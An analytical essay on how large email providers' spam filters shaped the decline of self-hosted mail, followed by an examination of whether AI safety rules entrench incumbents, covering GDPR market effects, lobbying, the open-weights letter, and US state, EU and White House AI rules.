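Every domain that receives email publishes an MX record, a DNS entry that names the server accepting its mail, so researchers can count how many domains each provider serves. The longest series is in Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. Berezin, who works for a marketing company, checks the million most popular domains daily and compares their mail servers' names with about 310 patterns for known providers. About 659,000 of the million have MX records. In 2016, 44.6% of the domains appeared to run their own mail server. On 18 July 2026, 22.4% did, while Google and Microsoft together received mail for 38.6%. The next-largest named provider, Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

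Some of the fall could come from a change in the list of popular sites used for the snapshots. In 2022 the list changed from Alexa's to Tranco, which has a somewhat different mix of sites and leans towards American and European domains.

The self-hosted share is probably too high in both years because, as Berezin acknowledges, a filtering service running under a customer's own hostname looks like self-hosting. A companion article, *The State of Email Infrastructure*, puts about 23% of domains in two groups whose servers have generic names like mail.example.com or mx1.example.com. The self-hosted share is very close to that figure, so Berezin probably infers self-hosting from such names.

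*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) found that a mail server's name can misidentify its provider. One company's server was called mailhost.gsipartners.com, but when contacted it identified itself as Google's. Going by names alone gave the right provider for only 40% of a deliberately difficult sample of 200 .com domains. Also using the greeting and security certificate that each server presents raised accuracy to at least 97% across the study's samples. By this method, the share of consistently popular domains that hosted their own email fell from 11.7% in June 2017 to 7.9% in June 2021.

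The two studies disagree about the level but not much about the trend. The self-hosted share shrank by about 7% a year in Berezin's series and by about 9% a year in Liu and colleagues'. The choice of domains matters a lot too:

| Domains counted | Google | Microsoft | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 659,000 popular domains, July 2026 (Berezin) | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| 93,538 consistently popular domains, June 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
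| 580,537 random .com domains, June 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| About 65 million domains, November 2020 (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 14.1% | 6.0% | Not measured |

GoDaddy, a web hosting company, had the largest share of the random .com domains, at 29%. DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026*, which covers 30 million zones, similarly finds that about three-quarters of domains use neither Google nor Microsoft. It suggests that most of these are small business sites whose mail came bundled with web hosting.

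These domain counts understate the power of the big filters, because gmail.com is a single domain with a huge number of users. If 60 of the accountancy firm's 100 clients have Gmail or Outlook addresses, Google and Microsoft decide whether its mail reaches most of its clients.

### Did the filters cause the decline?

Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, blames filters for making him give up the personal mail server he had run since 1999. He set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC and reverse DNS, enrolled in Google's and Microsoft's tools for senders, and got full marks on a test of his configuration. He had used the same address for ten years, only for personal mail, and says that it never sent spam. Large providers still blocked his messages, some of which vanished, so he moved his mail to one of those providers. If his account is right, ten years of good behaviour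 did not stop filters from blocking his mail, which is what happens when nobody checks whether the mail a filter deletes was legitimate.

Fenollosa also accused the large companies of blocking small servers on purpose to stifle competition, but conceded in a footnote that this "little conspiracy theory" was surely exaggerated. Google's published rules don't favour its own hosting customers, who have to meet the same requirements when they write to personal Gmail accounts. Any unequal treatment would be in the reputation scores, which outsiders can't inspect.

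Others, APNIC reports, think that server operators who can't get past these barriers lack the skills for the modern internet. Holzbauer and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Of the 436 mail providers they studied, most of them small, 58.5% verified signed DNS records, a fairly demanding security measure. Only 4 of the 13 large providers they tested did. But the researchers recruited volunteers partly through mailing lists for network engineers, so their small providers were probably better run than most.

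The third explanation is that owners left because hosted mail is easier. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) says that when something isn't easy, people pay somebody else to do it. Some of Liu and colleagues' findings support this. Web hosting companies, which employ professionals to run their mail servers, also lost share or held steady between 2017 and 2021, while services that screen incoming mail for customers grew. More than a quarter of the self-hosted domains that switched went to Google or Microsoft, but the rest moved to various smaller providers or no longer had a mail server that responded. If owners had only wanted to get past Gmail's filter, more of them would probably have chosen Google.

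One version of Fenollosa's argument, that the bulk-sender rules started the decline in self-hosting, can't be right, because self-hosting was already falling in 2017, seven years before the rules. The rules could still have sped it up. In Berezin's data, the self-hosted share fell by half a percentage point in the 30 days to 18 July 2026, compared with an average of about 0.2 points a month over the decade, though a single month is weak evidence.

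A bigger problem for the argument is that MX records show where a domain receives mail, whereas the filters obstruct mail it sends. An owner whose messages get blocked can keep receiving mail on their own server and send through a relay, a company that sends other people's mail from IP addresses with a good reputation. Most owners who wanted to keep their server would presumably try that first. Still, Fenollosa moved his incoming mail as well, so blocked sending can lead people to give up the whole server.

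Four comparisons would help to separate the explanations:

1. SPF records list the relays a domain uses. If filters are the main cause, many self-hosted domains should have added a relay before they moved their mailboxes. The archive behind Berezin's series goes back far enough to check.
2. When a blocklist adds a whole range, the innocent owners in it have done nothing to deserve it. If they abandon their servers faster than owners in similar ranges nearby, the filters are responsible.
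3. If the bulk-sender rules matter, departures should jump after February 2024 and May 2025, mainly among domains that send a lot of mail.
4. Researchers could send identical messages to volunteers' Gmail and Outlook accounts from a new, correctly configured server and from an established provider, and count how many reach the inbox.

Holzbauer and colleagues did something close to the fourth, but their volunteers wrote to the researchers' own servers. Of the small providers, 98.9% could deliver to the plainest test address. This shows that their software worked, but not whether Gmail would have accepted the same messages.

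Current evidence suggests that people probably moved their mailboxes to large providers mostly for convenience. Email filters better explain why so few people start a new mail server, and why those who keep one often need help sending mail from it.

### What the filters stop

Holzbauer and colleagues also measured how much spam two simple defences stop. They registered 50 expired domains, found that about a quarter still received spam regularly, and pointed those domains at servers with different settings. Greylisting cut the spam by 36.9%, and only 4 of the 436 mostly small providers failed to get their mail through. Refusing unencrypted connections cut spam by about two-thirds, but 10.1% of those providers could no longer deliver. All 13 large providers could deliver their mail under both defences.

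The stricter defence therefore excluded only providers in the mostly small group. Greylisting was more than half as effective and excluded about a tenth as many providers. Neither result measures how well Gmail's filter works, because it uses many more signals. Spammers could start using encryption if enough receivers required it.

The authentication standards have been less effective than their adoption suggests. Of the 458,467 domains in Berezin's data that publish a DMARC record, only 46.9% use it to request that receivers quarantine or reject every message that fails. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, requests no action. Berezin thinks the 2024 rules led owners to publish a record and do nothing more, since the rules require only that. Receivers have also been lax. Holzbauer and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 34 of 35 popular providers delivered forged messages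 to the inbox even though at least one authentication check had failed.

AI-written phishing makes the choice harder, because clumsy wording used to be one of the signs of a scam. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages from unfamiliar senders are phishing, and a filter that reads the text catches 90% of them, so five get through. If fluent, varied AI text lowers the catch rate to 60%, 20 get through. An operator judging senders alone could get back to five by refusing three-quarters of all these messages, but would also block about 710 of the 950 honest ones. Checking links, attachments and the age of the domain would work better, and AI can also improve filters. But a new firm has a young domain and no history, so almost any shift towards judging the sender hurts it.

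Google says it accepts no allowlist requests from email providers, although a list of trusted senders would appeal to the large providers and their biggest correspondents. Microsoft's experience suggests that such lists are risky, because an exception for a familiar name helps anyone who can imitate that name. According to *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks* (Touil, 2026), the company reported that exceptions set up by its customers applied to 63% of the spoofed business-service emails it saw in September 2026. Lists would work better if they required a valid signature, as the lists for web bots do.

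### How small senders get by

Most small organisations can still send email by paying a relay, which APNIC describes as a safe harbour. Because email uses open standards, the accountancy firm keeps its own domain and can move to another relay by changing a few DNS records. If a relay raises its prices, the firm can switch without telling its clients about a new address, whereas a user who leaves Gmail has to give contacts a new one.

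The intermediaries also depend on the same receivers. In December 2026 the relay SMTP2GO said that Microsoft was greylisting some of its senders, and it added a queue that improved delivery but slowed it down (Touil, 2026, *SMTP2GO Microsoft Greylisting*). After Microsoft introduced its bulk-sender rules, a commenter under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* complained that the rules were blocking forwarded mail, and that providers were struggling to reach the right people at the company. Forwarding breaks SPF because the forwarder isn't on the original sender's list. Another commenter, who had used a personal domain for over 20 years, blamed the rules when a ticket seller's verification message never arrived. These are anecdotes, but they show receivers changing the conditions and others finding out afterwards.

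Web agents could end up in much the same position as email, since Cloudflare and site owners decide which signed agents to admit. If email is a guide, an open standard for signatures will keep the system usable for small developers but won't prevent most of the traffic from passing through a few companies.

Fenollosa's proposed remedies would suit both systems. He wants bans that start at ten minutes and grow with each offence, no bans on whole ranges, a daily notice to the owner of a blocked server, and an appeal for legitimate senders, who might pay a fee. Ending range bans is the weakest proposal, because spammers would move between neighbouring addresses. The appeal fee is the most promising. At $20 an appeal, the accountancy firm would pay once, while a spammer who used 10,000 addresses would pay $200,000. Google and Microsoft would have to employ people to read the appeals, and neither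 has much commercial reason to do that for senders who aren't its customers.

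## Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Critics of AI safety rules often argue both that rules concentrate markets regardless of intent and that the largest firms shape the rules for that purpose. An article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes both claims, describing well-meaning guardrails that "double as moats" and incumbents who often write the regulation themselves. Either claim can be true without the other. The effect of rules on concentration is easiest to study where large firms didn't ask for the rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is close to such a case, because it restricts how companies use personal data, on which Google's and Facebook's businesses depend.

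### Website vendors after the GDPR

Most websites use outside vendors to show ads, count visitors and host videos. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts these vendors and often sends them an identifier that the GDPR treats as personal data. Researchers can therefore see which vendors a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 popular sites through 2018, using a service that made them appear to be in France, and recorded every vendor that each site contacted.

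A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began on 25 May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer web technology vendors, and three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, because websites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Google's and Facebook's services drove the increase.

A vendor's market share can rise without it gaining a customer if websites drop its smaller rivals. Suppose a market has 100 contracts, with 40 held by Google and one held by each of 60 small vendors. If websites cancel 15 of the small vendors' contracts, Google still has 40 contracts, but its share rises from 40% to 47%.

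This differs from the fixed-cost effect, in which small firms close because they can't afford to comply, because here customers chose which vendors to use. A site owner worried about legal risk has a reason to prefer vendors whose compliance they trust, and may trust a larger vendor more. A hospital held responsible for its AI model's mistakes might likewise choose OpenAI over an equally safe start-up.

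The GDPR's formula for fines may have added to the effect. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company that earns €1 billion worldwide but only €5 million in the EU could be fined €40 million, or eight years of its EU revenue. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share, and Johnson and colleagues suspect this is why. The AI Act also bases its fines partly on worldwide turnover, so small foreign providers with few European customers may be among the first to leave the EU market.

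Most of this effect did not last long enough to count as entrenchment. By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. The exception was advertising, the category that regulators criticised most. Its concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its starting point at the end of the year.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw no penalties. In that case, firmer enforcement might have made the concentration last longer. Vendor use had also been growing for over a decade, so it might have been higher by December without the GDPR. When fines came, they fell mainly on the largest companies. France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, and the newspaper site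 lefigaro.fr €50,000 the following July.

Later work by Peukert and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues cite, used data collected from the United States and also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant role. New businesses also gained, since the use of vendors selling privacy tools more than doubled.

### Apps after the GDPR

The findings on mobile apps are more dramatic but less reliable. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

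In their explanation, a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced what apps could earn from advertising, so fewer ideas seemed worth pursuing. The developer of an existing app already knows what it earns and only has to compare those earnings with the cost of compliance. Weak apps should therefore leave the market together when the law takes effect, while launches can start to fall earlier.

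Such a rule can also keep out apps that people would have wanted, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they got from apps. An AI rule that discouraged 100 small developers could similarly prevent one or two serious competitors from emerging, and nobody would know which ones.

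The estimate that a third of apps left because of the GDPR is probably too high. Google was clearing outdated apps from its store around the same time, and the store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's App Store, whose developers faced the same law, had about as many apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and judged that these came too early or too late to explain the exits, but critics say the researchers overlooked this clean-up.

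In a survey of 650 German app developers, which doesn't rely on app store data, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had quit, though those who remained may have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway. The GDPR probably pushed out some small apps, but the survey doesn't show that large developers gained as a result.

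### What AI safety rules might cost

There are few good estimates of what AI safety rules cost developers of different sizes. A $2 million audit that would cripple a small start-up would take about 0.7% of the $300 million a year that Moonshot was earning in June 2026. For Anthropic, with sales running at $81 billion a year, it would take less than 0.003%. The smallest community banks spend about three times as large a share of their running costs on complying with regulation as the biggest community banks do. If AI safety rules work the same way, small developers without an exemption would be hit hardest.

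Spending on compliance may also do little to improve safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to business customers. The company decides how much evidence to give outsiders, such as documents and test results, and how much to spend on preventing harm. In the model, customers won't buy without a minimum amount of evidence, so the company provides exactly that amount. It then spends on prevention only as much as the expected penalties justify. Customers who would find it expensive to switch have little leverage even if they find a fault, so they check less carefully, and the company has less reason to prevent harm.

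In one worked example, an AI system with no precautions has a 60% chance of causing harm. When customers find it expensive to switch providers and nobody independently audits the company, the company reduces that chance to 37%. Making switching easier lowers it to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a rule could impose paperwork costs that burden small firms most while leaving much of the danger in place. Easier switching would improve safety and help small competitors win customers.

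### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that firms want regulation because the state can subsidize them, keep out newcomers, fix prices and restrict substitutes for their products. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

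Industries often win regulatory disputes because each company has more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule let three AI companies charge 100 million customers an extra $10 a year each. Each company would gain about $333 million a year, which could fund extensive lobbying for the rule, while few customers would contest it to save $10.

*Law Proofing the Future* also cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which explains that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

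Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture has to show that the industry meant to turn policy to its own advantage, that it acted on this intention, and that policy moved away from the public interest as a result. Without such a test, any rule that suits a large company could be called capture.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, which also covers lobbying that weakens rules. The public interest is hard to define, because the policy experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to providing legal certainty.

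Intent is often the hardest thing to prove, because sincere and self-interested people can want the same rule. Economists illustrate this with American bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competitors. The R Street Institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. If the comparison is right, a company could profit from a safety rule whose advocates sincerely believe in it, and the company's own executives could have both motives.

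### The lobbying record

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave critics their best-known example in May 2023, when he told a US Senate hearing that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. A licence is the kind of barrier to newcomers that Stigler described. Supporters of strong rules knew of this objection, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal published two months later, cites Stigler alongside licensing schemes for airlines and power plants. Altman's request does not meet the Carpenter and Moss test, however, because Congress never passed a licensing law.

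Large developers have since resisted binding rules more often than they have asked for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that applied mainly to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Anthropic gave it qualified support after legislators amended it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower successor that became law. The same year, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. These positions show little sign of a common plan among the largest companies to use safety rules against small rivals.

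OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how strict state laws should be. In July 2026, Axios reported that they had endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version left out these provisions.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. The 17 interviews were with people in government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most didn't think the industry had already captured US policy. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they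 had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That is no longer true, since Anthropic now takes in $17 billion a quarter. The other said such barriers hardly matter next to billion-dollar training runs. That argument is now stronger for frontier models, but it never applied to small specialised ones.

A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. The strategy is hard to detect because a responsible company with good safety practices would recommend the same law.

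*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies or governments can bend regulation, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The defence of such behaviour that articles reported most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

The counts depend heavily on judgement. Two researchers labelled each article separately and chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. A quarter of the articles came from a collection about capture, so they were bound to contain examples. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Still, both their results and the interviews indicate that the industry mostly argues for fewer rules.

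Much of the money going into AI policy seems to support the same argument. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have pledged tens of millions of dollars to campaign groups to promote policies that suit the industry. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them.

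Successful lobbying against a safety rule can't be an example of a safeguard entrenching a company, because the safeguard never takes effect. The lobbying may still harm the public, and it may well count as capture. Newcomers lobby too, and according to two experts in Wei and colleagues' study, the French start-up Mistral used a former government minister, Cédric O, to seek an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

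### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic fits Stigler's theory better than the other large developers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it has backed state AI laws and proposed an aviation-style regulator that would screen advanced models before release. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, action against large-scale distillation, and tighter controls on chips for China, including on the "workarounds" used to get access to them.

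The US government soon did much of what Anthropic had sought in two of these requests. In September, US agencies published their advisory on distillation, and in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Anthropic stood to gain, because both measures hinder the Chinese laboratories whose open-weight models compete with Claude.

It is much less clear that Anthropic caused the change. The House had passed its bill on remote access in January, and the US Trade Representative was calling Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft before Amodei's post. Anthropic could still have had some influence, because it had been asking for similar measures for longer, but many officials had their own reasons to want an advantage over China.

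Anthropic also had little influence over how the government treated it. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips, according to The Next Web. Anthropic may still have had influence on other issues, but it would be odd to say it had captured a government that was forcing its best products off the market.

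Amodei's stated reasons are national security and the prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells its models to the US government and for defence, so its argument about China is really that the wrong state might have powerful AI. The firm says this may be sound policy but isn't a safety argument. The objection is fair, but it doesn't prove a commercial motive, because someone can prefer American power to Chinese power without having a financial interest in the company. The evidence on intent is therefore inconclusive, and the case for regulatory capture is weak without stronger evidence of intent.

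### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the original version of the letter, lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face among the signatories. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, which briefly made the dispute look like one between sellers of closed models and almost everyone else. OpenAI was among the 32 signatories reported a day later in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and Google joined over the same weekend. By 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

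Stigler's example of butter producers helps explain who signed. Closed and open-weight models are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Chips and cloud computing are complements to both, because every model needs computing power. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) makes a similar point, that how a company earns its money can help predict its position.

| Company | What it mainly sells in this market | What restrictions on open weights would do to it | What it did in July 2026 |
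|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Reduce the number of models that need chips | Signed at once and started an alliance for open models |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | Leave its cloud customers with fewer models | Organised the letter and signed at once |
| Google | Closed models, cloud computing | Help its models but hurt its cloud business | Signed over the weekend |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Remove cheaper competitors | Signed by the next day |
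| Anthropic | Closed models | Remove cheaper competitors | Didn't sign, but said it opposed a ban |

OpenAI is the exception, since the theory predicts that it would not sign the letter. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may have signed partly because it publishes an open-weight model. It may also have wanted to avoid the criticism that Anthropic was about to receive.

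Signing didn't commit OpenAI to much either. The letter says open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and opposes only premature restrictions, so a signatory could still support mandatory testing. It also defends distillation, which OpenAI has warned against, but allows for targeted legal action against unlawful copying. Amodei, who didn't sign, agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights strengthen competition for some uses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public positions are therefore closer than the list of signatories suggests. Both companies may tell officials something different in private, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive behind closed doors.

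Critics who say a rule protects "incumbents" need to specify which ones. Restricting open-weight models would help companies that sell closed ones, above all Anthropic, the leading API seller. Leaving open-weight models unrestricted helps small developers and their customers, but it also helps Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which are themselves incumbents. Even if the government expanded start-ups' access to computing power, as requested in the letter, Nvidia would sell more chips and Microsoft would probably sell more cloud services.

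The test for capture applies equally to the companies that signed the letter. They had a commercial interest and acted together, and the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. If testing open models before release would serve the public, this could be the kind of capture that most experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared, in which the industry prevents a useful rule. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly championed open-weight models before the letter appeared, so the signatories may have been asking for something he already wanted.

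## Rules that spare or help small and open developers

Lawmakers can exempt small firms from rules whose fixed costs would drive them out of a market. The new AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois largely do this, and the EU and the White House have exempted some open models.

### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Renting H100 chips for that much computation would cost about $70 million, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. The laws define a large frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including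 the revenue of its parent and sister companies. A start-up that had trained a frontier model would therefore count as large as soon as Google bought it.

A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has light duties. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it must publish seven facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. An ordinary model card can include the seven facts, so publishing them might take an employee an afternoon.

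Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. They also publish summaries of their risk assessments and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states.

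New York's law is even more lenient toward small developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek fines only from large developers and exempts academic research at the state's universities. Large developers must also fund the office that administers the law, in "pro rata shares" that the law doesn't define. If ten companies split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold and a negligible share for Anthropic. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue would make each company pay the same percentage.

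These laws probably do little to entrench anyone. The heavy duties fall on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change a developer's duties, because none of the three laws exempts open-source models. Alibaba would count as a large developer if it trained an open-weight model above the compute threshold.

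### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and has no revenue test. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold need not prepare the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption requires a truly open licence, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that bar commercial use.

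| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations (about $70 million of rented chips) | 10²⁵ operations (about $7 million) |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for the heavy duties | None |
| Open-weight models | Same rules as closed ones | Lighter documentation below the compute threshold, full duties above it |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | Probably not covered | Covered if it takes more than a third of the original training compute |

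Moonshot was below the revenue threshold in mid-2026, so if training Kimi K3 took more than 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot would owe California only a short report and notice of any serious incident. In the EU it would have the same full systemic-risk duties as OpenAI. The European rule is more likely to entrench the leaders because it puts a fixed cost on the firms close behind them, though that cost may be small compared with what these firms spend on training.

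### Growing and fine-tuning

A revenue threshold can discourage growth, but few companies would stay small to avoid the cost of an audit. Suppose the Illinois audit costs $2 million. A company with revenue of $499 million could earn another $2 million and spend all of it on the audit. But that is only 0.4% of $500 million, and a successful AI company is likely to pass through this range within months. The company also gets some notice, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If Moonshot's revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, California would treat it as large from January 2028.

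Rules on fine-tuning affect many more small developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If everyone who fine-tuned a model inherited the original developer's duties, a student using a rented chip could be regulated like a company.

California's text is slightly ambiguous about whether the student is covered. It counts the operations in a model's original training run as well as in later fine-tuning. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the student has used almost none, so the student seems exempt. Even if a court disagreed, the student would owe only the seven facts and the incident reports.

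Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that means spending about $23 million on chips, far more than almost any fine-tuner spends.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should drop compute thresholds altogether and regulate companies based on what they spend. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year.

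Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts ability well. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, improved its answers by using more computing power while it reasoned. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Counting the operations is also hard. A law has to settle whether to include those used to generate artificial training data, or those used in a failed run that the developer restarted. Developers would have a reason to count in whatever way kept them below the threshold, so regulators might have to audit training records. If the rules instead applied to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

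Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some risks don't come from a particular model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies. Banks and insurers present a similar problem, since their products change quickly and depend on how the whole firm behaves. American law often regulates the firm itself in those industries.

A spending test gives small developers certainty, because a start-up with a $20 million budget knows that it is exempt however efficient its training becomes. New York moved partway toward such a test with a 2026 amendment that replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A spending test would be better than a revenue test in one respect, because a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would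 count as small under the state laws but not under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test.

The weakness of both tests is that a cheap model can also be dangerous. Moonshot was well below the states' revenue threshold when Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered. Small developers therefore cannot count on staying exempt.

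### The White House framework

The White House's framework goes further than the state laws in sparing open developers, but the government has kept its terms secret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out a mandatory licence.

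Officials completed the framework by 1 August. It would exempt open-weight models and focus on top products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order* had also named Google among the expected participants.

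On its own, the exemption should help open-weight developers catch up. Delaying only closed models by 30 days would cut open-weight developers' four-month lag by about a quarter. The actual effect is probably smaller, because closed-model developers can run the government's review alongside their own testing.

The framework's secrecy, by contrast, favors the largest developers. On 9 September, 28 groups, including the free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the framework. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026) argues that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" may encourage regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

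Reports differ on who has seen the White House's AI model evaluation framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the meeting on 4 August, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some smaller firms evidently attended, but nobody has published a list.

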